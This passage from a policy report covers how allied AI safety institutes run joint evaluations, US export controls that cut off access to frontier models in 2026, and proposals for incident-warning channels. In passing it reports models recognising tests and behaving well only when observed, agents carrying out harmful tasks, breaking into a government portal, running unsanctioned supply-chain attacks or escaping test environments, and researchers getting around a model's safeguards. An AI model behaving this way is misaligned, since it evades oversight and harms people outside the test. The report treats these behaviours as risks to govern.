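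The choice of puzzle set affected scores most. In the basic set-up, the two models solved roughly 57% and 68% of one set but only about 8% and 11% of the other. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no clear effect on scores, although agents worked much longer without the tool. A higher randomness setting lowered one model's scores but not the other's. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process barely helped, even for a model that hit the limit in 81% of its failures on the harder set. Prompts changed the reading scores a lot in the pilot but the hacking scores very little here, so institutes cannot know beforehand which differences they can ignore.

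Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Someone has to read the logs before a government concludes from a low score that a model is harmless.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs, though Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and both countries translated and analysed results. Wealth alone does not explain this, since Canada is rich, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya could check the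 Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tools.

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third. Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, have continued on their own. They had noticed that agents struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they tested this in 12 routine office and web tasks.

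### What the members agreed

After San Diego, the members published eight points of agreement and some open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The eight points would be familiar to any laboratory scientist. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should match the test conditions to its purpose, check the quality of the work, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can follow. They should also state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures.

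Five questions remained open, and members have since published papers on three of them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

- Should an evaluation start from an account of how the measured ability could cause real harm? No member paper is listed.
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? France's institute advises them to start from the decision that the test will inform, and to try a quick test before a thorough one.
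- What should they publish? Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would hold back details that could help someone make a weapon or defeat safeguards.
- How flexible should report templates be? No member paper is listed.
- How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and settings, and not just the model inside it? Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and a mix of automatic and human scoring.

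In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, the *Best Practice* on automated evaluations. Automated evaluations are tests that software or an AI judge scores without a person checking each answer. The members wrote this voluntary guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

Its most useful advice is that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but need not always use the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adjust the prompts to it, but on different tasks from those used for the final score, so that the prompts are not tuned to the test. As a rule of thumb, the document sets aside two to five tasks for first exploration, 70–80% for tuning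 and 20–30% for the final test.

The members also advise evaluators to keep full logs, run small trials first and record whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators should compare AI judges' grades with human grades on a sample of answers. The same model may have different abilities depending on which company hosts it, so evaluators should record the host they used and investigate if their scores differ much from published ones.

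The document covers less than its title suggests. It excludes tests of how much a model helps a novice, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how it tends to behave, and it covers tests of agents only in passing. These tests matter most for biological attack, cyber attack and loss of control. Starting with the easiest tests is reasonable for a first document, and the members say they will give agents particular attention next. But a government could follow all of this advice and still not know whether a model is a high-consequence risk.

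### Thirty successes and forty-two

Suppose the institutes in Tokyo and London each give the same model 100 hacking tasks, drawn at random from one large collection. The model succeeds at 30 in Tokyo and 42 in London. The difference looks large, and if members had set a capability threshold at 35, the model would have crossed it only in London.

Chance could explain the gap, however. If a model solves a share p of such tasks, its score on n tasks varies by luck with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much luck typically moves it, is:

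√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.067

The standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the 12-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they dismiss chance as the explanation. If the true success rate were the same in both cities, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in thirteen. With 400 tasks in each city and the same percentages, the standard error would halve and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

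If the two set-ups were identical, the institutes could pool their runs. They would have 72 successes in 200 tasks, or 36%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The model would be close to the threshold, and neither government could tell whether it was above or below.

The institutes in London and Tokyo would learn more if both had used the same 100 tasks and compared their results task by task. London might have solved everything that Tokyo solved, plus 12 more. For luck to explain that gap, it would have to favour London on all 12 tasks, like a fair coin landing heads 12 times in a row. But if London alone solved 27 tasks and Tokyo alone solved 15, the gap would still be 12, and luck would be a plausible explanation. The totals are the same in both cases, so institutes need each other's logs as well as their scores.

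Running more tasks does not remove a gap caused by different set-ups. Suppose that Tokyo stops each run after ten minutes and London after an hour, and that 12% of the tasks take the model between ten minutes and an hour. With 10,000 tasks each, the institutes' scores would still differ by about 12 points because of the time limits, and the standard error of that gap would be only 0.7. Better prompts or an extra tool can also create such a gap. In the pilot's reading test, the British and American scores were 9.4 points apart. If the published margins are standard errors, that is nearly 19 times the gap that chance would typically produce.

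The institutes can find the cause by exchanging set-ups. If Tokyo runs London's code and gets about 42, the set-up explains the gap. Both scores are then correct, but they measure different things. London's score is the better guide to a dangerous ability, since a real attacker would not give up after ten minutes.

### From common tests to mutual recognition

Mutual recognition of test results would spare developers from putting the same model through ten versions of one test, and it would let small members rely on tests they cannot afford to run. The case for it depends on four assumptions: institutes use comparable methods, they have equal access to the models, governments trust the tester, and models behave in tests as they do in use. If all four hold, a second test costs money and adds little knowledge.

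Members can make their testing methods comparable one test at a time. In the pilot, sharing code and logs brought three scores on a mathematics test to within two points of each other. Members could do the same for a hacking test if they fixed the version of the code, the prompts, the tools, the time limit and the state of the safeguards. The July guidance is too loose for this because it lets evaluators choose their settings as long as they record them. Tests are hardest to make comparable when people or AI judges must decide what counts as harmful, as the Canadian reviewers found.

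Equal access has been easy so far because the exercises mostly used open-weight models, which any institute can download. With a closed model, the developer or its government can refuse access, as the American order of June 2026 showed. Tokyo can accept London's result without having access itself, which is part of the attraction. But a state that can never run the test cannot check the result either, so its dependence on London would be one-sided. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead at least one part and be free to publish.

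Governments find it harder than scientists do to trust a tester. CAISI says openly that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and other institutes presumably do the same for their own countries more quietly. An ally that receives a clean CAISI result for an American model would be right to ask for the logs. Such trust can take years to build. When the United States and the EU agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, the American regulator first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state, and finished only in 2019. AI institutes made a small start in the third exercise, when Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English answers. The institutes could make such checks a condition of recognition, though they would need separate rules for results too secret to send abroad.

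The assumption about behaviour is the weakest. In the third exercise, agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, and one carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. The July guidance acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has a good way to measure this. Models may also cheat, for example by finding the answers online.

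A model may behave well only when it detects a test. This weakens a government's own tests too, so it is no reason to prefer them to foreign ones, but it does make recognising other members' results riskier. If ten institutes test a model in ten different ways, one of the tests may expose the behaviour, whereas if nine governments accept the tenth's result, the model has to pass only once. Members could safely begin by recognising simple measurements, such as a score on an agreed set of hacking puzzles. For the gravest risks, they should keep several different tests running, even where one would be cheaper.

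## Access to frontier models across allied borders

An institute can only test a model it can access. The strongest models run on servers that American companies control, so a tester in London or a power company in Rotterdam needs permission from one of those companies to use them. Since June 2026, they have also had to consider that the US government can overrule the company's decision.

### From a subscription to a copy of the model

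Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defence programme. An ally might want either version, or something different from both.

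Ordinary use means using a released model with its safeguards on. For example, a hospital in Lyon might use Fable 5 to write software. Ordinary use brings most of the economic benefit of AI. The danger to others is fairly small because the safeguards block most harmful requests, but the hospital comes to depend on a service that someone abroad can switch off.

Chosen organisations can get a stronger or less restricted model before everyone else to use for cyber defence. A power company, for example, can then find and repair flaws in its control systems before criminals have a comparable tool. But the model could be used to attack other people's systems if even one partner is dishonest or careless.

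Pre-release access lets a government or outside tester study a model, rather than use it for work, before users get it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that none remained at release. Leaked test results like these would help an attacker, and slow testing can delay a release.

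An ally that has the weights can run the model on its own computers without asking anyone. It can also remove the safeguards, and a thief could copy the weights from its data centre. Ordinary customers never receive the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights of the leading closed models stay in the United States.

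Government access to a model for testing does not guarantee that the country's customers can keep using it. The UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British customers lost access to the model three days after it launched.

### The June restrictions

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April 2026, and by early May the White House had opposed a plan to give more organisations access to it, according to Claims Journal (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced wider access anyway. The same day, President Trump issued an executive order that invited developers to show their most advanced models to the government before anyone else.

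Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

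Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that security experts who wrote to the Commerce Department also argued that other models had such abilities. If they were right, the order denied defenders a useful tool without doing much to limit attackers.

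The government may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

Access returned in stages, starting with US organizations. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing partners abroad still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic "coordinated" with the government about them.

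Anthropic made commitments in return for the reversal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from a letter that Reuters saw: to find and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. These terms determined whether customers in allied countries had service, but no ally was a party to them.

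### An export that never leaves the building

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department sends such letters fairly often, mainly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the method is not new but calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

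Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, sets out the two legal grounds for these controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

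Neither ground fits well. A user in Paris who queries a model in Virginia receives an answer, but no software or weights. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over such use, which suggests that it does not already have it. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also a poor basis for cutting off civilians in allied countries such as Canada.

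One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. If the case ends because the controls are no longer in force, the court will not have decided whether the order was lawful, and the next commerce secretary can send the same letter. Allied governments would be unwise to count on an American court to restore a service that their hospitals need back within days.

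### What became of the "trusted partners"

The order reached G7 leaders shortly before their summit in Evian. According to three diplomats cited in the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, several delegations raised wider access with the Americans at the opening dinner on 15 June, mainly with Lutnick, who had signed the order. One of the diplomats said that the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies.

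An ally could have more control over access if the partners were countries rather than companies. With Britain as the partner, British ministers could decide which hospitals and banks came first, whereas with companies as partners, Washington could pick a British bank directly and the British government might have no say. The diplomats did not settle which kind of partner the scheme would have. Japan Today reported that President Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but no G7 government appears to have announced an agreement that creates the scheme.

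An American programme kept the phrase but had a different purpose. Under the June executive order, companies could offer their strongest models to the US government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, who would get them before the public. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing these partners. The order also lets the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report that a new body called Gold Eagle would approve who gets the strongest models. The White House described participation as voluntary.

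Officials briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know the capability thresholds or the list of partners. The confusion continued in September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described places on the list as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. An ally that wanted to apply had no published form, standard or deadline.

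Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, had told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should help shape the controls so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Europeans got their access company by company instead. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that access to Mythos came five months after Anthropic's first announcement, and more than three months after the company agreed to it in principle. Other people were already using both models by then, so the access helped ENISA prepare Europe's defences but came too late to change either model before release.

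### AISI in the queue

British testers had been in a far better position. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister's statement that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, all in voluntary collaboration with developers. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

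The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week offering AISI's services to the world.

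AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee in a letter earlier in the month that the institute lacked Anthropic's latest model but had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint. A senior US official said the policy was to test every new frontier model in the US first. That may be consistent with de Zoete's letter, since US agencies could have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it. Outsiders cannot easily check this because British ministers refuse to give a running commentary on which models AISI tests.

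The White House dropped its request within three weeks. The *Telegraph* reported the change on 11 October, and the next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit, but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Neither government is known to have published terms that AISI could cite in a future dispute.

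### Should American agencies go first?

The White House said it made the request so that it could secure American systems before partners received the models. A model that finds unknown flaws becomes dangerous once someone careless has it, and US agencies run some of the most heavily attacked networks in the world.

But American and British hospitals run much of the same software. When an American tester finds a flaw in a common program, the maker has to write the fix, which then protects customers in both countries. The American head start mostly helps with problems peculiar to American networks. British hospitals are still exposed to anyone who gets a similar ability from another model, and according to Anthropic, the abilities behind the June order were already widespread.

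The official's other reason was that these are American companies. That explains why the US can test first, but not why the UK has to wait, since two institutes can test one model at the same time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before release, the US review takes 30 days and AISI needs 20. If AISI has to wait, it gets 10 days and must drop half its tests, and the developer has no time to fix the problems AISI finds. If both start at once, the developer has the last 10 days for repairs. Axios reported that officials also asked companies in August to submit models as close to their final form as possible, which leaves even less time for a second tester.

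Leaks are a better reason for caution, because every extra tester adds people who could disclose secrets, accounts that thieves could steal and another test environment from which a model might escape. The AI Security Institute faces these risks too. In 2026 it published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests, and on 1 October it described security changes it had made and work that remained.

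Yet the US government had accepted a larger risk of leaks in June, when it restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations and their foreign employees. AISI is a single institute with vetted staff, so it must be easier to guard. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic may have chosen AISI over the EU's AI Office to limit leaks, because AISI had a proven record and the AI Office did not. Fear of leaks therefore justifies choosing partners carefully, but it is a poor reason to exclude AISI.

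Allies can also argue that they share the danger, sometimes before a model is on sale. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint lists an Australian government website among the systems that models reportedly attacked during testing. Australians suffered the consequences of a test they did not control, which gives them a fair claim to know what is being tested, even if Americans could argue that the episode calls for fewer testers and tighter controls on testing.

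They also bring skill. On 28 September AISI published an evaluation which found that, in simulated settings, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that others then install. CAISI might have found the same thing, but models can recognise a test, so an American official should want a capable second team that does not rely on American test methods.

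The commercial argument is about trust in the product. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that US senators warned the administration that unpredictable limits could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models that look easier to get. Trump seems unworried, telling Axios, "We are leading everybody by a lot." A bank that needs the best model does have few alternatives this year, but a ministry choosing a supplier for the next ten years has more time and more reason to find one.

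On balance, the United States has a good claim to early notice of a dangerous model, and perhaps to a few days of exclusive access when officials can name the American system they need to repair. It has only a weak claim to exclude a proven allied tester for a whole review.

### Can anyone guarantee access?

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who want governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. The June order shows why contracts are not enough, since it forced Anthropic to cut off customers who had them.

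Governments could give each other promises of very different strength:

| Form | Nearest example | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Policy favour | AISI's access after October 2026 | A phone call from the White House |
| Written agreement | UK–US institutes' agreement, April 2024 | Another office ignores it |
| Exemption in export rules | Defence trade with Australia and Britain, since 2024 | New regulations or a new law |
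| Treaty right | None for AI models | Withdrawal after notice, or a security exception |

Access granted as a favour is quick to arrange and may be enough while relations are good, but the ally has to keep earning it. Narayan had to lobby for access that AISI had held for most of three years. A government that has to lobby for access may hesitate to criticise an American model or fine an American company.

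The British and American institutes had already signed a written agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, which included sharing model access, according to the British institute's summary. The agreement did not prevent the September 2026 request, which came from a White House office that had not signed it. A better agreement would bind the whole US government and specify how much warning an ally gets and who hears its complaints.

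The defence trade exemption is a useful precedent. In 2024, after Congress changed the law, the State Department allowed many military goods and technologies to be exported to Australia and Britain without individual licences, but kept a list of sensitive items that still need one. Congress could create a similar exemption for AI models, though officials would be tempted to exclude the newest and strongest models, which are the ones AISI most wants to see.

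A treaty would be the firmest guarantee of access, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, and governments nearly always keep an exception for national security. A notice period for withdrawal also gives less protection for AI than in other areas because new models are released so often. The United States left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019 after giving six months' notice. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so six months' notice might protect access to little more than one generation of models.

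Under all four forms, a promise from Washington not to block a model does not oblige the company to hand it over. The EU has tried to close that gap with its AI Act, which lets its AI Office demand information and carry out evaluations. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that the Commission expected to use powers that began in August 2026 to get Mythos if necessary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, prefers this published legal basis to the secret American threshold. It also notes that developers hesitate to open up to the AI Office because it is a regulator. AISI got access earlier partly because it could not punish anyone. If Brussels demanded a model that Washington had forbidden the company to export, the company would have to break either EU or US law.

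Rather than a permanent right of access, allies could seek a more modest US commitment to consult them before a cut-off, give reasons to officials with clearance, and keep named hospitals, grid operators and testing institutes connected during the dispute. Lutnick's letter of 26 June already exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and he could have included AISI or a Dutch grid operator. Developers would also need to be able to tell one country's users from another's. If Anthropic had been able to do this in June, it could at least have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, and an exemption for allies would have been possible.

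### What national computing capacity would change

Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and concluded that Europe needs its own AI. The European Commission had already announced plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres meant to give the region its own supply of computing power. In Britain, RUSI reports, a group including the defence firms BAE Systems and Babcock plans to build what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model.

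A country with its own computers still needs a model to run on them. The easiest choice is an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off and which would handle most of the daily work of a hospital or tax office. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. The United States has also reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if it persuaded allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of models and their fallback.

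Woodward and Rogoyski prefer running frontier models locally. An American developer would place a copy of the weights in a guarded data centre in Britain, for example. The US government could order the developer to stop providing updates and technical help, but the copy would keep working unless the developer had built in a remote shut-off. This offers more protection than any written promise, but it is also the hardest arrangement to get, because the developer would have to trust foreigners with its most valuable property and the US government would give up the leverage it used in June. The US government might agree to it for a slightly older model protected by American guards.

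The two consider it nearly impossible for Britain to train a rival frontier model. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States might deny it the GPS signal. The comparison works as a warning to Washington that allies will build their own versions of systems they cannot trust. It is less encouraging as a plan for Europe, because a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, while a frontier model falls behind within months and Europe would have to keep paying for new ones.

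Much of the protection that allies want is cheaper than any of this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best models then available had made almost no progress. Yet the real attacks on record exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that money spent on fixing these weaknesses improves safety more today than the same amount spent on training a model.

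A middle power should fix its passwords, keep an open-weight model ready and negotiate for a local copy of a recent American model. Its hospitals could then get through events like those in June. Its testing institute would still have to ask an American company, and perhaps the White House, for access to the next model before its release.

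## Incident warnings and secret findings

An ally that cannot examine a new model can still protect itself if somebody warns it in time. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but the Australian public did not learn of it until September. Allied governments have no common rule on who should pass on such news or how fast.

### Incidents, near misses and warning signs

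An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes real harm, such as a break-in, an injury or a power cut. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm, but luck or a safeguard prevented it. A warning sign is a finding that suggests a later incident is more likely, even though nothing has happened yet, such as a test in which a model designs a working attack on hospital software.

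The OECD uses the term "hazard" for both near misses and warning signs. It helps for a warning system to separate them, because an engineer can usually describe a near miss safely once the fault is fixed, while a full description of a warning sign may show an attacker what to do.

One event can be both an incident and a near miss. The Hugging Face hack of July, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as inadvertent, was an incident for that company but only a near miss as a case of loss of control. OpenAI reported in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, which suggests that there were warning signs before any harm was done. A duty to report near misses is meant to reveal such signs.

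### Three audiences

A company reports an incident to its own government so that someone with legal powers can step in. The report can be long and confidential, and it can include the model's name and exactly what went wrong.

Allies need a warning so they can protect their own systems. A Dutch grid operator, for example, has to know which equipment is at risk and what to disconnect, but it rarely needs to know how the developer found the problem.

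The public needs to know enough about an incident to take precautions and to judge whether the company and the ministry did their jobs. Criminals also read public warnings, so officials often hold them back until a repair is ready. This delay is reasonable while engineers are working on the repair, but harder to defend once they have finished and disclosure risks only embarrassment.

### A warning channel, step by step

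No allied warning channel for AI incidents exists, and the Paris declaration did not create one. A working channel would need rules on six points:

1. Who must report: the developer first of all, but also cloud companies and testing institutes, because a developer may not notice an incident or may not want to.
2. To whom: one office in each country, which answers the telephone at night.
3. In what time: a deadline that starts when staff have good reason to suspect an incident, since a company could otherwise investigate for weeks before "discovering" one.
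4. In what class: a short scale of severity that every member uses.
5. Under what protection: an assurance that an honest report will not become the main evidence against whoever made it.
6. Who may pass it on: a marking on each warning that tells the recipient whether it can go to a company, to another government or to the press.

The classes might look like this, with deadlines chosen purely for illustration:

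| Class | Example | Own government | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | An agent is loose in a power grid | 1 hour | At once |
| Serious incident | A model broke into another organisation's computers, and staff stopped it | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Near miss | A model tried to leave a test, and a safeguard blocked it | 15 days | Monthly summary |
| Warning sign | A test reveals a new dangerous ability | 72 hours | Case by case |

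Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning, a developer in Toronto notices that an agent has escaped its test environment and is changing settings at the port of Rotterdam. The agent is still active, so this is an emergency, and by ten the company has called the Canadian office. Canadian officials phone their Dutch colleagues and send every member a half-page notice. The notice describes the type of system attacked and the traces to look for, but leaves out how the agent escaped. The Dutch may show it to the port's engineers, but must ask Ottawa before sharing it with anyone else. By Tuesday the company has stopped the agent, and the Canadians downgrade the emergency to a serious incident. The full report follows weeks later.

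Companies would care most about the fifth rule. American aviation has a well-tested version of it. Since 1976, NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, has collected pilots' reports of near misses and removed the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots file many reports on these terms. AI developers might do the same, although, unlike pilots, they may worry that reporting a mistake will hurt their share price.

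### Fifteen days and seventy-two hours

American states have written the first of these deadlines into law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A large developer subject to both laws will probably write one report and meet the earlier deadline.

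How a law defines an incident matters more than how quickly it requires a report. Under California's law as passed in 2025, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe. State officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold, so the 15-day reporting deadline did not apply.

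Allies need to classify incidents the same way. If Britain counted every escape from a test as serious and California counted only those that hurt somebody, Britain would report far more serious incidents than California for the same models. An official in Tokyo who received a "critical" report from one government and no report from the other could not tell which was better informed.

A report to California would not automatically reach an ally. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. A warning for the British government would have to go through the US federal government, where officials could decide not to pass it on.

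The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a better model because it sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. Allies could adopt a common scale of harms without changing their own deadlines. Each report would then carry a label from that scale, so officials in Brussels and Canberra could understand how a report filed in New York had been classified.

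In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed an open letter asking for an international body with a register of security incidents. A register works more slowly than a warning channel and will not help in an emergency, but it can reveal patterns that no single country would notice. If ten members each see two odd near misses a year with the same family of models, each may put them down to chance, but an analyst who saw all twenty would start looking for a cause. Members could build such a register without sharing secrets, because a report of a near miss is useful even without the company's name.

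### Preparing for a crisis

A warning system also determines how ready governments are when something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules on frontier AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry, and China cannot accept inspectors examining model weights. A crisis could briefly change that by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. They argue that any good outcome would depend on what governments had already prepared.

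They compare three crises. After the financial crash of 2007–08, governments intervened heavily and built lasting rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world and demanded payment, led states to strengthen their cyber agencies, working largely through networks of experts. Governments improvised their response to COVID-19, and the study treats it mainly as a cautionary tale. From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues draw four factors that decide the outcome:

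- whether people see the event as a shared crisis and not as one company's accident;
- whether somebody has the authority to act, and others accept it;
- whether channels for cooperation already exist;
- whether the main players' incentives point the same way.

They therefore recommend that governments draft treaty texts in advance, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and give AI safety and security institutes a formal role in emergencies, with enough funding to carry it out. Governments should also invest in tools for shutting down or repairing a model quickly, plan how to explain a crisis without causing panic, and build back-channels between experts. Companies should share more of what they know, since they hold most of the data on what models can do and how they fail.

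The advice on institutes and back-channels is the most useful for allies, because it costs little and helps even without a major crisis. The ready-made treaty is a weaker idea. A treaty drafted for a runaway model may not suit a bank collapse, and a frightened US government might still refuse inspectors. Three crises are also few to generalise from, and each was of a different kind.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had reportedly known for years about the software flaw that the tool exploited, and told Microsoft only after the theft. Microsoft issued a repair in March, but many organisations had not installed it by May, and the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. One ally's secrecy about a flaw in software that all the allies used therefore harmed patients in another allied country.

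### How intelligence allies share secrets

The Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is the closest intelligence partnership in the world. Its members share under originator control, so the agency that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. If the NSA sends a report to New Zealand, New Zealand cannot pass it to the Netherlands, even paraphrased, without the NSA's permission.

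The rule encourages sharing, because an agency that could not control where its secrets went would hand over far fewer. Agencies soften the restriction with a "tearline", a short version of the report, printed below a line, that the recipient may pass on. It gives the conclusion but leaves out how anyone learned it.

Some Five Eyes warnings are public from the start. In May 2025, agencies from four of the five countries published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. On 22 June 2026, a joint Five Eyes statement warned governments and businesses about attacks using frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it read, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. It told boards to make sure their defences worked under pressure and to use AI to strengthen them. The advice was sound and any company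 could follow it, but it lacked specific details that engineers could act on immediately. The statement came ten days after Washington had barred citizens of the other four countries from Anthropic's newest models.

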